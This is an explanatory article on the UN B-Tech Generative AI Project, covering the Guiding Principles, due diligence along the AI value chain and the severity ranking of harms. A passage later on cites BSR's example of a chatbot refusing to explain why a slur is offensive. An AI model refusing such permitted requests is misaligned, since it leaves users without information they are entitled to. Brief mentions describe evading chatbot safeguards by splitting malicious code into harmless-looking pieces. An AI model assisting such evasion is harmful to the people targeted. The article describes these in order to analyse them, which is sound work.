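# The UN B-Tech Generative AI Project and its 2023 foundational paper

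## The Guiding Principles, B-Tech and the launch of the generative AI project

The B-Tech Generative AI Project is a programme of the Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR). Its staff work out what the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, a 2011 standard, mean for companies that build or use generative AI and for the governments that regulate them. Generative AI systems, such as chatbots, produce text, images, audio, video or code at a user's request. The project's main publication is "Advancing Responsible Development and Deployment of Generative AI", released in November 2023, which B-Tech calls its foundational paper. In it, B-Tech argues that the Guiding Principles already give states, developers (who build a model or a product based on one) and deployers (who use it in a particular setting) a framework for preventing and remedying harm.

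How much weight that argument can bear depends on what kind of standard the Guiding Principles are.

### The Guiding Principles

The 31 Guiding Principles apply to every state and every business, whatever its size, sector, location or ownership. John Ruggie, a political scientist who served as the UN's Special Representative on business and human rights, annexed them to his final report to the Human Rights Council, the UN's intergovernmental human rights body. The Council endorsed them unanimously in resolution 17/4 of 16 June 2011. Shift, a non-profit that specialises in the Guiding Principles, publishes the text and official commentary online.

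*The practical application of the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2022), OHCHR's report to the Council about technology companies, describes the three "pillars" of the principles. Pillar I is the state's duty to protect people against abuses by third parties, including businesses, through policy, regulation and the courts. Pillar II is the corporate responsibility to respect human rights. Companies should avoid infringing these rights and should deal with the harms connected to their activities. Pillar III is access to remedy. People whom a company has harmed should be able to have the harm put right through a court or another complaints body, for instance by compensation, correction or an apology.

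These pillars do not have equal legal force. Pillar I restates treaty obligations that states already have to protect the people in their territory. A state can breach these obligations by failing to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuse by companies, though it is not responsible for every such abuse. The responsibility of companies is, in the words of the commentary that Shift reproduces, "a global standard of expected conduct", distinct from legal liability, which remains largely a matter for national law. It applies in addition to national law, so a company cannot meet it merely by obeying weak local rules, and it applies even where a government neglects its own duties. Under the general principles at the head of the document, however, nothing in it should be read as creating new obligations in international law. A person harmed by a chatbot therefore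 cannot sue the developer for breaching the Guiding Principles as such, and would need a claim under a national statute or doctrine.

OHCHR traces the authority of the Guiding Principles to the unanimous vote of 2011 and to support from a wide range of groups, including the private sector. This agreement is valuable in a field where governments and companies rarely accept the same text, though a company gives up less by agreeing to a standard of conduct than by agreeing to a law.

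A company's responsibility to respect human rights also covers harms connected to it through its business relationships. These include relationships with others in its value chain, which is everyone involved in a product, from suppliers to final users. Human rights due diligence is a company's continuing process of finding, acting on, tracking and reporting its harms to people's rights, a sequence that BSR, a business network and consultancy, takes from Principles 17 to 21.

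For governments, the commentary recommends a "smart mix" of national and international, mandatory and voluntary measures. It leaves them wide discretion. In particular, human rights law does not generally require or forbid states to regulate what their companies do abroad. The largest generative AI developers have their headquarters in a few countries and users in nearly all of them, so much depends on what those few home governments choose to do.

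### The B-Tech Project

B-Tech (short for the Business and Human Rights in Technology Project) is OHCHR's attempt to apply this general standard to one industry. OHCHR held informal consultations in the spring of 2019 and discussed a draft scoping paper that June in Tunis, alongside RightsCon, a digital rights conference. On 6 August OHCHR (2019) announced the launch and asked for written comments on the draft by 2 September. Many respondents stressed the role of the state and wanted it addressed throughout the project, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Key takeaways from written submissions received from the open consultation*. They also asked B-Tech to look at technology companies beyond "big tech".

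The final version, OHCHR's *UN Human Rights Business & Human Rights in Technology scoping paper* (2019), followed in November. Its premise is that looking at a problem through all three pillars helps to settle which responsibilities belong to states and which to companies. Internet Governance Forum's *Business and Human Rights in Technology Project* (2019), the notice for a session that introduced B-Tech, lists the four areas of work in the scoping paper:

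- human rights risks in business models;
- due diligence and "end use", meaning what customers and others do with a product;
- accountability and remedy;
- the smart mix of regulatory and policy responses.

In 2022, OHCHR described government responses to digital technology as "reactive and ad hoc", and wrote that much of the technology sector had not engaged with the human rights risks of its activities. It proposed wider use of the existing standard, with more guidance on how to use it.

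Much of that guidance takes the form of short papers. The series opened in October 2020 with the UN B-Tech Project's *An introduction to the UN Guiding Principles in the age of technology* (2020). Ruggie had traced corporate abuses to "governance gaps created by globalization", a mismatch between the reach of economic forces and the capacity of societies to manage the consequences. B-Tech saw a parallel in the speed of technological change. The UN B-Tech Project's *Taking action to address human rights risks related to end-use* (2020) followed in December and dealt with the expectation that companies will scrutinise and adapt their own practices and influence peers and business partners. The UN B-Tech Project's *Addressing Business Model Related Human Rights Risks* (2021), written for investors and governments as well as companies, dealt with risks built into the way a company makes its money.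 OHCHR notes that the series as a whole covers all three pillars.

B-Tech also called the papers in its earlier series "foundational papers", so the label does not uniquely identify the 2023 paper on generative AI, but it does indicate what kind of document that paper is. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OHCHR B-Tech Project releases guidance on implementing the UN Guiding Principles* (2021) explains that B-Tech released the earlier series to frame discussion among different groups, as a step towards more practical tools. The papers interpret the Guiding Principles, which the Human Rights Council had endorsed, but the Council did not vote on the papers themselves.

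Company representatives meet B-Tech staff in a closed group, the Tech Company Community of Practice. According to the UN B-Tech Project's *B-Tech presents the Tech Company Community of Practice (CoP)* (2021), twelve companies took part in 2021: Apple, Cisco, Cloudflare, Ericsson, Facebook, Google, HPE, Microsoft, Salesforce, Twitter, Verizon and Vodafone. Each company nominates two people to attend online "core sessions" on due diligence and remedy. Each is also asked to send its chief executive or another senior figure to a yearly dialogue with the High Commissioner. Two or three outside experts join every core session as "critical friends". The group publishes briefing notes, blog posts and case studies that do not name the company.

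UN Today, a magazine for UN staff, describes the group as a "safe space". A human rights manager can describe a company's failure there without it being reported in the press, but outsiders cannot match a lesson to a company or check whether the company acted on it. UN B-Tech Project's *B-Tech Community of Practice reflections on status of business respect* (2021), one of the group's own products, reports on the industry as a whole that more technology companies were publishing human rights commitments that cite the Guiding Principles, "but not all". The members in 2021 included Google, Microsoft and Facebook, which were large AI developers by then, but no member existed mainly to build AI models, and OpenAI was not a member.

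B-Tech's third method is open consultation. OHCHR prepared its 2022 report at the Human Rights Council's request, and held an online meeting of experts on 7 and 8 March that year to inform it. The profile *Office of the United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR)*, on a site run by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, lists the agenda as the state duty, the place of the Guiding Principles in technology regulation, the corporate responsibility and access to remedy. B-Tech's other work includes public webinars for company staff, a tool that helps investors question technology companies about their business models, a working group of companies and civil society organisations, a programme for Africa, and the generative AI project.

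### From the first statement to the Geneva summit

OHCHR began the generative AI work around May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. That start date is an inference from the UN B-Tech Project's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* (27 November 2023), in which B-Tech attributes its findings to "six months of research and consultation".

The project's earliest dated public statement appears to be from September 2023. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre posted it on the 18th as *B-Tech calls for rights-respecting governance and responsible business conduct surrounding artificial intelligence* (2023). In it, B-Tech called for the development, deployment and regulation of generative AI to rest on human rights, with the Guiding Principles as the framework for business conduct. B-Tech took this position some two months before it published its findings,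 and the 2019 scoping paper had started from much the same premise about digital technology in general. The project therefore began from the premise that the Guiding Principles were useful, and its research went into showing how they apply.

On 27 November B-Tech announced the foundational paper, a taxonomy listing ten groups of human rights that generative AI puts at risk, and an overview of what companies were already doing about human rights and responsible AI. B-Tech presented the recommendations as the product of a "first phase" and said that responses to them would shape its work in 2024.

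All three documents were probably public by 27 November 2023, although some evidence suggests a later date for the taxonomy. One circulating copy has a file date of May 2024, and Lazzaro (2024) treated the taxonomy as a recent report in *A UN Report on AI and human rights highlights dangers*, a Fortune magazine newsletter from early June 2024. But the UN B-Tech Project included the taxonomy in the list of documents it announced in November 2023, under the slightly different title "Taxonomy on Generative AI Human Rights Harms". A May 2024 policy brief on a UN site, *Human rights-based principles for AI governance and business* (United Nations, 2024), also dates the foundational paper to 2023. The later file date probably comes from re-saving or reissuing the taxonomy.

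B-Tech led the work with help from outside. Global Network Initiative's *GNI Joins Panel on Applying Human Rights to Gen AI* (2024) credits three organisations with supporting the papers, without dividing up the labour among them:

- BSR (Business for Social Responsibility), which has more than 300 member companies, also helped B-Tech to convene the summit that followed.
- Shift helped to convene the summit as well.
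- The Global Network Initiative (GNI), an alliance of technology companies, civil society groups, academics and investors, supplied a speaker for one of the summit's panels.

BSR brought the most direct experience of the industry. *Applying the UNGPs to Technology* counts around 100 human rights assessments among BSR's work with technology companies over two decades. BSR also helped to set up GNI. In October 2023, a month before the foundational paper, it published *Generative AI*, a set of questions and answers that told both developers and deployers to act consistently with the Guiding Principles and carry out human rights due diligence. BSR set aside the question of whether AI threatens humanity's future as "largely irrelevant for business decision making today". Its experience is a reason to take its advice seriously, but it is also a consultancy that carries out the kind of assessments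 it recommends.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, is not among the supporters that GNI names. Its clearest contribution is a parallel standard, its guidelines for multinational enterprises, which make recommendations on responsible business conduct. The May 2024 brief combines these guidelines with the Guiding Principles in a single proposed framework for AI.

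Three days after the announcement, on 30 November 2023, B-Tech held a day-long Generative AI Summit in Geneva alongside the twelfth annual UN Forum on Business and Human Rights. Geneva Internet Platform's *UN B-Tech Generative AI Summit* (2023) lists three aims, which were to present the papers, identify practical uses of the Guiding Principles, and discuss how to implement them for generative and other general-purpose AI. Companies, governments, investors, academics and civil society groups took part. The panel on practice, where Ramsha Jahangir spoke for the Global Network Initiative (GNI), discussed how a company should rank the risks of a generative AI product and how it can take the whole value chain into account. GNI acknowledges that applying the Guiding Principles to technology companies presents "novel and nuanced challenges".

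Volker Türk, the High Commissioner for Human Rights, opened the meeting. He said that governments and other bodies widely accepted the need to govern AI, but that their initiatives were mostly inconsistent with one another and often gave human rights too little emphasis. Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press freedom group, published the fullest account of the speech, *UN High Commissioner Urges Global Collaboration for Human Rights-Centric Governance*. In that account, Türk said that generative AI "presents a paradox of progress". It could help solve some of humanity's most complex problems, but it also heightened risks to dignity and rights. He warned about disinformation in the elections due in 2024, promised to keep pressing for effective remedies for victims, and urged technology companies to accept their share of responsibility for providing them.

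According to Media Rights Agenda's summary, Türk also said that the Guiding Principles and the OECD's guidelines might not be enough on their own, and that AI would need legal, regulatory and multilateral frameworks grounded in human rights. This is a paraphrase, so he may have put the point more or less strongly. His remarks, made the day his office presented the foundational paper, do not contradict it, because Pillar I expects states to legislate and B-Tech's announcement asks them for regulation as part of the smart mix.

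In mid-2025, OHCHR again reported to the Human Rights Council, at its 59th session, on how the Guiding Principles apply to technology companies, this time focusing on AI. The report's recommendations include a call for states to require human rights due diligence across the whole life of an AI system, according to University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations*. Another report, published on 18 June 2026, concerns states' obligations under international human rights law and again centres on due diligence, according to University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights* (2026).

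## The paper's case that a framework already exists

By late 2023, governments, international bodies and companies had written many principles, codes and draft laws for AI. The foundational paper's argument starts from B-Tech's observation that these initiatives "have tended not to incorporate the due diligence expectations" found in two international standards of business conduct, the Guiding Principles and the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises. Pacharapan Roehrl, who quotes the passage in the United Nations policy brief of May 2024, also applies it to two General Assembly resolutions on digital technology and AI, adopted in December 2023 and March 2024, after the paper came out. Roehrl writes that both resolutions refer to the two standards, but neither endorses them or adapts them to AI.

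B-Tech wrote "tended", and there was at least one prominent exception. In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, issued guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. According to the International Bar Association's *G7 Hiroshima Process international guiding principles for developing advanced AI systems*, these texts call on private companies to act in line with the UN Guiding Principles and the OECD guidelines. The association takes this to mean that companies should carry out due diligence and set up ways for people to complain. The G7 texts only refer to these older standards, so a developer still has to read the standards themselves to find out what to do.

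The number of AI standards and initiatives has grown since. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, in *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025), reports more than 1,000 AI-related standards and over 50 governance initiatives based on ideas of ethics, responsibility or safety. OHCHR had argued against this kind of growth in its 2022 report to the Human Rights Council. It wrote that if states and companies aligned with one existing standard, expectations would be predictable for companies and for the people at risk, and companies could compete on equal terms.

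That reasoning assumes that the existing rules are roughly right and that the problem lies in applying them. OHCHR's survey of UN human rights work on new technologies, which the Council discussed in mid-2024, supports this assumption. According to a summary of the presentation by the Geneva Centre (2024), a human rights organisation, gaps in protection came from weak implementation rather than a lack of established obligations. The survey is not an independent assessment, however, because it included OHCHR's own work. The Council had moved in the same direction in 2023, when it adopted a resolution that encourages states and technology companies to implement the Guiding Principles for new digital technologies, though the passage is in the preamble and creates no duty.

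B-Tech's announcement of 27 November 2023 summarizes the foundational paper in three claims, and this account relies on that summary. The UN B-Tech Project says that states and companies should focus on harm to internationally agreed human rights. It says that the Guiding Principles show how to govern companies along the whole value chain. It also says that thorough due diligence by the developers of advanced foundation models (large general-purpose models on which others build products) would give everyone further along the chain an important basis for managing risk.

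### Harm to agreed rights as the focus

Many AI policies promise systems that are "safe", "responsible" or "ethical". These words have no fixed meaning, so a company can largely decide what its safety policy covers. B-Tech prefers the vocabulary of human rights because it directs attention to specific harms to people's dignity and equality. It also comes with agreed norms for judging and responding to impacts, and gives groups with different interests a shared language. OHCHR made a similar point in its submission on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, calling human rights a useful foundation for a process that includes companies and civil society alongside governments.

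The existence of agreed norms is probably the most important of these reasons. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to stop repeating political falsehoods before an election. An instruction to be "safe" doesn't help the company decide how much legitimate political speech it may block in the process. Human rights law has a test for this conflict, which courts and UN bodies developed for governments. Any restriction on expression needs a clear basis in published rules and a legitimate aim, and it should go no further than the aim requires. A company that uses the test still has to make a judgement, but outsiders can check that judgement against a standard other than the company's own policy.

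B-Tech compiled the taxonomy to show what this focus covers. It sorts real-world examples of risk into ten groups of rights, which the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and other human rights instruments protect:

- freedom from physical and psychological harm;
- equality before the law and protection against discrimination;
- privacy;
- ownership of property;
- freedom of thought, conscience, religion and opinion;
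- freedom of expression and access to information;
- participation in public affairs;
- work and earning a living;
- the rights of children;
- rights to culture, art and science.

Lists of AI risks that start from safety often leave out property, work and culture. A translator who loses most of her income to a chatbot may not have been harmed by any "unsafe" output, but her loss clearly bears on the right to work. Including a right in the list does not settle who should win a dispute. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration protects both everyone's share in culture and science and authors' interests in their own works. A novelist who objects to a developer using her books as training data can appeal to the protection for authors, while the developer may try to appeal to the public's share in culture and science.

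Roehrl takes several examples of harm from the foundational paper, including a rise in gender-based violence committed with technology. If a man uses an image generator to make a sexual picture of a colleague, he may cause her psychological harm and invade her privacy. If she then stops speaking in public, he has also limited her freedom of expression and perhaps her participation in public affairs. A company that treated the picture only as a data protection problem would record the invasion of privacy but miss the other harms.

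Another example is the amplification of racial and ethnic stereotypes. An employer might use a language model to summarise job applications, and the model might describe equally qualified candidates more or less favourably depending on their names. The rejected candidates would have a complaint under the rights to equality and to work, but they would struggle to detect the harm because each sees only their own rejection. This is a reason to ask the companies involved to look for such effects themselves, as due diligence requires, instead of waiting for complaints.

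The taxonomy distinguishes old risks that generative AI makes worse from new kinds of risk. Most of the examples that Roehrl repeats are old risks, such as stereotypes that a model amplifies or disinformation campaigns that it makes much cheaper to run. The production of child sexual abuse material, which the foundational paper also mentions, is harder to classify, because the crime is old but an offender with a generative model can make new images without taking a new photograph.

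B-Tech's argument does not depend much on where the line falls. A right describes what a person is entitled to, whatever technology threatens it, so the same list of rights can still apply when the means of harm change. A standard written around one generation of systems has to be updated for the next. This is perhaps the best reason to think that a 2011 document that does not mention generative AI could govern it. Companies still may not spot a new harm in time. Roehrl stresses that the harms of AI are still changing and that people will need to identify new ones as they appear.

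The taxonomy lists examples of potential harm that can help a company decide where to look, but the company needs its own assessment of how likely or serious each harm is in its product. Researchers have tried to make that assessment more exact. *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI* (2025) sets out a method, based on the Guiding Principles, for evaluating a model's outputs. The evaluator identifies tasks in which the model could plausibly harm human rights in a particular context, designs measures for the dimensions of the risk, including its likelihood, and then compares the results across uses. The method suggests that rights can guide testing as well as policy statements. Its scope is narrower than B-Tech's because it covers a model's outputs but not the supply chain behind them.

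### Companies along the whole value chain

B-Tech's next claim concerns who has to act. The announcement names three groups in the generative AI value chain, and an OECD paper of 2023 on accountability in AI, which Roehrl summarises, gives a detailed description of each:

- **Suppliers of AI knowledge and resources** include people who create content, companies that provide or label data, operators of digital infrastructure and makers of hardware.
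- **Actors in the AI system lifecycle** plan and design a system, collect and process its data, build and test the model, deploy it, and operate and monitor it. They can be companies, research institutions or states.
- **Users and operators** range from banks, investors and manufacturers to individuals and public authorities.

The OECD's description counts developers as actors in the AI lifecycle however they distribute their models, including as free open-source software. States appear as builders and users of AI as well as regulators. A government that buys a chatbot to answer questions about welfare benefits therefore has to consider its own conduct as well as the supplier's.

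The Guiding Principles suit a chain like this because they extend to a company's business relationships. A regulator that addressed only the developers of large models would leave out the workers who prepare the data and the employers who use the finished product. According to a summary by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, OHCHR's 2025 report on AI draws attention to the often exploitative conditions of people who do "data enrichment", which means labelling and preparing material for AI systems. Testing a model's answers would not reveal this harm, because it occurs before the model has produced anything.

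The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, has produced the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. It covers public authorities and private bodies that act for them. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights points out that each signatory decides how far, if at all, to apply the treaty's measures to other private companies. The Guiding Principles cover those companies but are not legally binding.

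The Council of Europe is more cautious about the Guiding Principles than B-Tech is. Its handbook page *Relevant non-binding instruments* says that they "may provide a framework" for human rights impacts across the AI value chain. It adds that nobody has yet developed general guidance on corporate responsibility specific to AI, and mentions the foundational paper only in a footnote to that sentence. The two positions are compatible if B-Tech's argument is that the basic standard exists but needs interpretation. They would conflict if B-Tech meant that companies already had all the instructions they needed, but its continuing programme of guidance suggests it did not.

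### What B-Tech asks of states

Companies cannot govern the whole chain among themselves, and B-Tech asks states to use a smart mix of regulation, guidance, incentives and transparency requirements. OHCHR's 2022 report gives examples of these measures for technology companies in general.

Regulation means enforcing laws that require companies to respect human rights or have that effect, periodically checking whether the laws are adequate, and filling any gaps. A law can serve this purpose without mentioning human rights, as data protection law often does. As an incentive, some governments make export credit (state-backed loans or insurance for companies that sell abroad) depend partly on human rights due diligence, though this only influences companies that want the credit. As an example of guidance, OHCHR cites US State Department advice meant to help companies prevent foreign governments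 from misusing products with surveillance capabilities. The transparency element consists of reporting rules. OHCHR argues that comparable information helps people better understand the risks and compare how companies respond to them.

In the September 2023 statement that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre posted, B-Tech had called for AI laws, policies and standards with these features:

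- companies consider the full range of human rights when they assess risk, because generative AI has so many applications;
- they apply due diligence consistently and address the most severe risks to people;
- the rules reach the whole value chain, from suppliers to end uses;
- incentives and enforcement provisions accompany the regulation;
- legislation makes clear what process companies should follow, with appropriate notice, due process and non-discrimination;
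- governments and companies consult the people with a stake in the outcome in a meaningful way;
- people who suffer harm have easy and direct access to remedy.

Most of these features concern how a company should proceed. A law that followed the list would oblige companies to look for harms and deal with what they find. It would not have to set a maximum error rate for chatbots or a size above which a model needs a licence. Roehrl reports a worry that the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems by level of risk, could quickly become outdated as general-purpose AI spreads. A duty to investigate goes out of date more slowly, which is an advantage in a fast-moving field. But a company can go through the process and leave the harm in place, so a good deal depends on the list's items about enforcement and remedy.

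B-Tech also wants policy coherence, at home and in international negotiations, so that a government does not undermine in one department or forum what it supports in another. Ana Beduschi and Isabel Ebert had already applied this idea to AI in *The relevance of the smart mix of measures for artificial intelligence* (2021). They called for more coherence to overcome "siloed agendas", in which separate groups of officials deal with parts of the same problem.

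The AI Act is an example of what can go wrong when companies follow only the law. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights notes that the Act bans certain AI systems inside the European Union but allows companies to export them to other countries, and calls this a double standard. A company that follows the Guiding Principles could not use the export rule as an excuse.

OHCHR has kept the smart mix and become more specific about its mandatory part. It now recommends bans on some uses of AI as well as due diligence. Its June 2026 report again recommends combining regulation and incentives in line with the Guiding Principles, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the report also says states should keep public registers of the AI systems that public bodies use, publish human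 rights impact assessments, and give people a right to contest decisions made with AI and to have a human review them. If nobody can effectively reduce the risks, states should not deploy a system or should prohibit particular uses. CADE lists policing, border control, migration, welfare administration and military applications among the areas that may need stronger limits.

### Due diligence at the foundation model

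The last of the three claims concerns companies that develop foundation models. Many businesses may build on the same model, and its developer makes decisions that they cannot easily inspect or reverse, such as which data to train it on. If the developer investigates the human rights risks carefully and shares its findings, each of those businesses can use them as a starting point for its own assessment. If it does not, hundreds of smaller companies may have to search for the same fault separately, with less access to the model and less money.

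For example, an employer might use a model to summarise job applications. The foundation model developer can test whether the model describes people differently depending on their names and, if it does, retrain it or warn customers. The software company that turns the model into a recruitment product can remove names before the model sees an application. But only the employer knows which jobs are at stake and whether a manager reads the applications or simply accepts the summaries. Good work by the developer makes the later assessments easier, but the software company and the employer still need to do their own.

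BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain*, which used methods based on the Guiding Principles, supports this picture. Deployers decide where and how to use the products, which can create risks specific to the setting, and individual users influence the results through their prompts. BSR concludes that an assessment has to consider the entire chain. This fits B-Tech's wording, since an "important basis" for risk management is not a complete system. However, the claim depends on developers sharing information they control. If a developer doesn't share a thorough assessment, it may still improve the model, but the employer can't use it.

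In 2023 B-Tech had some evidence that AI companies could carry out human rights assessments, but less evidence that the results reached companies further down the value chain. Its September statement cited Google's assessment of a tool that recognises celebrities and an assessment Microsoft had commissioned of its cloud and AI technologies for business customers. B-Tech took the use of this approach by some leading AI companies as a sign that human rights were a "promising foundation" for generative AI. Both examples show that a large company can apply the Guiding Principles to an AI product. However, a foundation model is harder to assess than a narrow tool such as celebrity recognition, because its developer cannot foresee most of its uses. A successful assessment of a foundation model would also be more valuable to others.

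Timing is another reason to begin with the developer. Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026) says that human rights usually enter the discussion only after a company has deployed a system, people have been harmed and the courts have become involved. By then a fault in the foundation model may have spread to many products. B-Tech's response is a toolkit for building human rights into every stage of an AI system's life. OHCHR and its partners, including the Global Network Initiative, held a side event in Geneva on 8 July 2026 to discuss the human rights issues involved.

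## The due diligence asked of developers and deployers

B-Tech wants AI companies to follow the procedure set out in 2011 in Principles 16 to 22 of the Guiding Principles. A company commits to respecting human rights, assesses its impacts, acts on what it finds, tracks whether the action works, communicates the results, and helps put right any harm it has caused or contributed to. The four steps from assessment to communication are human rights due diligence in the strict sense. In the foundational paper, B-Tech adds its view that thorough due diligence matters most at the foundation model in the generative AI value chain. Most of the practical detail comes from later guides, especially the value chain assessment that BSR published in February 2025 and the eight practitioner guides that accompany it. BSR describes B-Tech's 2023 papers as the theoretical foundation for its own.

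In a hypothetical case, a developer trains an image model and sells other companies access to it. An app maker with five employees uses the model in an app that turns an ordinary photograph into a sexual image of the person in it. A man uploads a photograph of a colleague without her consent and sends the result to people at work. The app maker has the duties of both a developer and a deployer because it builds a product and offers it to the public, even though it did not train the model.

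### Making a policy commitment

Principle 16 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights calls for a public commitment to respect human rights, approved at the company's most senior level. The statement should draw on relevant expertise and set out what the company expects of its staff, business partners and others directly linked to its products. The company should also reflect the commitment in its operational policies, which the commentary says include pay incentives, procurement and lobbying. A developer that makes the commitment but rewards its managers only for fast releases has therefore not completed this step.

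Many AI companies already have "AI principles". BSR's *Practitioner Guidance Human Rights Based AI Governance* recommends basing these on human rights, then adding ethics and "trust and safety" work (a field that grew out of moderating online platforms). Human rights set a minimum, so a company can promise more than those rights require but not less.

In the illustration, the commitment should lead the model developer to prohibit customers from making sexual images of real people without their consent. Its sales staff would need the authority to turn away customers who intend to make them. The app maker could not sincerely make the commitment while keeping its main feature.

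### Assessing the impacts

Under Principle 18, a company should find out how its activities and business relationships affect particular people in a particular setting. It should do this before it starts a new activity, before major decisions such as a product launch or entry into a new market, when conditions around it change, and periodically after that. It should consult the people who may be harmed, or independent experts and civil society groups where direct consultation is impossible. A company can include this assessment in its ordinary risk management, provided it looks at risks to people as well as to itself.

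BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025) adapts this step to AI. The assessment can cover a whole model, a single feature, a use, a business partner or a sale. Assessors should consider how one harm can lead to another. If a chatbot reveals personal data, someone may use the data to find and attack the person. Assessors should also consider how small harms accumulate. One image with a gender stereotype does little damage, but a tool that consistently produces such images may, over time, contribute to a rise in gender-based violence. Some risks appear only when people combine tools. A user might ask a chatbot for pieces of code that are each harmless, then assemble them into a malicious program elsewhere. A test of the chatbot's individual answers could easily miss this. BSR acknowledges that these assessments are more qualitative than quantitative, do not replace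 technical testing, and may leave out risks that do not concern people.

The requirement to reassess before entering a new market matters especially for AI because companies often sell the same product around the world. Research ICT Africa reports a complaint from the Geneva panel of July 2026 that most AI products reaching Africa, Asia and Latin America come from elsewhere and are designed without regard to local regulation, data or labour markets. Due diligence then becomes a compliance exercise the company completes before the product arrives.

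The model developer cannot examine every app its customers might build, but it can foresee that some of them will want sexual images of real people, test how readily the model produces these from a photograph, and consult organisations that support victims. The app maker needs much less investigation to identify the harm, because its product is designed to make these images. However, it would learn little from surveying its users, since the people most at risk are those in the photographs.

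### Ranking harms by severity

Companies usually find more problems than they can deal with at once. Principle 24 tells them to begin with the most severe, or with those that a delay would make impossible to put right. Principle 14 gives three measures of severity, which BSR explains with definitions from the UN's interpretive guide:

- **Scale** is how grave the harm is.
- **Scope** is how many people it affects.
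- **Irremediable character** is how far it is impossible to restore those people to the same or an equivalent position.

The Guiding Principles give no formula for combining the three, and under the commentary, severity is relative to the other harms the company has found. BSR's guide adds likelihood, which Principle 24 does not mention.

Suppose the model developer also finds that its model produces worse pictures from requests in Swahili than in English. This problem may affect more people than the sexual images do, and it may amount to discrimination, but the developer can largely correct it by retraining the model. The sexual images gravely harm each person in them, and nobody can recall every copy. The developer should therefore deal with the sexual images first, even if poor Swahili results would lose it more customers, because the ranking concerns harm to people.

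Having only five employees does not excuse an app maker from due diligence. A small company may have simpler procedures than a large one, but under the commentary to Principle 14, its measures should still match the severity of the harm.

### Causing, contributing and being directly linked

How a company must respond to a harm depends on its connection to that harm. Principles 13 and 19 distinguish three kinds of connection, and BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025) gives a generative AI example of each.

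| Connection | Test | BSR's example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes the harm | Its own acts or omissions are enough to produce the harm | A security company designs a surveillance tool and uses it on political dissidents | Stop or prevent the harm, and provide remedy |
| Contributes to the harm | It enables or encourages someone else to do the harm | A supplier knowingly gives a developer data with a lot of toxic and discriminatory content | Stop contributing, use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm, and provide remedy |
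| Is directly linked to the harm | Its only connection is through a business relationship that ties the harm to its operations, products or services | Bad actors get round a chatbot's robust protections and create disinformation | Use its leverage; it may help with remedy but does not have to |

The distinction between contributing to a harm and being directly linked to it matters most because, of the two, only contributing obliges a company to provide remedy. BSR relies on three factors from B-Tech's 2020 paper on end use to draw this distinction. A company may contribute by making the harm easier, for instance by customising a product in a way that invites misuse, or by encouraging the harm through design or marketing. It may also contribute through poor due diligence, if it knew or should have known about a harm and did nothing.

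The last factor gives companies a reason to investigate, since a developer cannot protect itself by failing to look. But BSR concedes that the line can be unclear, depends on context and may shift over time. The company is also usually the first to judge its own position, and it has an interest in concluding that it is only directly linked.

In the illustration, the man who made and shared the picture caused the harm. The app maker at least contributed, because it designed and sold the app for this purpose. If it had made sexual images of real actresses for its own advertisements, it would have caused that harm itself. The model developer's position depends on what it did beforehand:

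- If it banned this use, checked its customers and had filters that worked well in testing, and the app maker lied about the product and found a way round the filters, the developer is probably only directly linked.
- If it had no rule and no filter, although the misuse was easy to foresee, it probably contributed.
- If it was directly linked at first but kept selling access after victims complained, it may have moved into contributing.

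### Using leverage and acting on the findings

Leverage is a company's ability to change the wrongful practices of whoever is doing the harm. Under the commentary to Principle 19, a company should use any leverage it has and, if it has none, try to gain some, for instance by offering incentives or working with other companies. If this fails, it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing whether doing so would harm people. The decision is harder when the relationship is "crucial", meaning it supplies something essential that the company can't reasonably get elsewhere. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see a change.

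BSR's risk mitigation guide lists contract terms, checks on business partners, training, user interface design and joint action as ways to exercise leverage. Foundation model developers can use leverage with both their data suppliers and the companies that build on their models.

The model developer in the illustration has a great deal of leverage over the app maker because it can cut off access. Under Principle 19, the developer should also assign internal responsibility and budget for responding, so someone there needs the power to suspend a paying customer. If the developer had published the model for anyone to download and run, it could not withdraw the copies and would have to do most of its useful due diligence before release.

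BSR warns against two habits from other kinds of risk management: "risk tolerance", where a company accepts a certain amount of risk and does little or nothing about it, and offsetting harms against benefits. The commentary to Principle 11 likewise states that good works do not make up for a failure to respect human rights. The app maker therefore has to remove the feature and cannot defend its product by pointing to satisfied users or donations to a women's charity.

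A safeguard can also harm people. BSR gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot why a racial slur is offensive and is refused an answer because the question contains the slur. For such conflicts, BSR proposes "counterbalancing", a method modelled on the reasoning of human rights courts. The company applies the tests of aim and necessity that human rights law sets for limits on expression, and also asks whether the restriction discriminates and whether the core of the restricted right can be preserved in another form. BSR accepts that more than one answer may pass these tests, in which case the company should consult the people concerned.

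If the model developer blocked all nudity, it would also block medical illustrations and much art. A ban on sexual images of identifiable people who have not consented is narrower and serves the same aim. But to verify consent, the developer might have to collect identity documents, which creates a privacy risk that it would also have to address.

### Tracking and communicating

Under Principle 20, companies should check whether their response works, using suitable indicators and feedback from inside and outside the company, including from the people affected. BSR suggests drawing on AI companies' existing systems, such as model performance monitoring and user reports. The model developer could measure how often test requests for sexual images of real people succeed before and after it changes a filter. The number of complaints can mislead, because if the app maker switches to another company's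 model, complaints to the developer may fall while the app harms as many people as before. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's summary, OHCHR's 2025 report tells companies specifically to monitor how well their measures reduce gender impacts.

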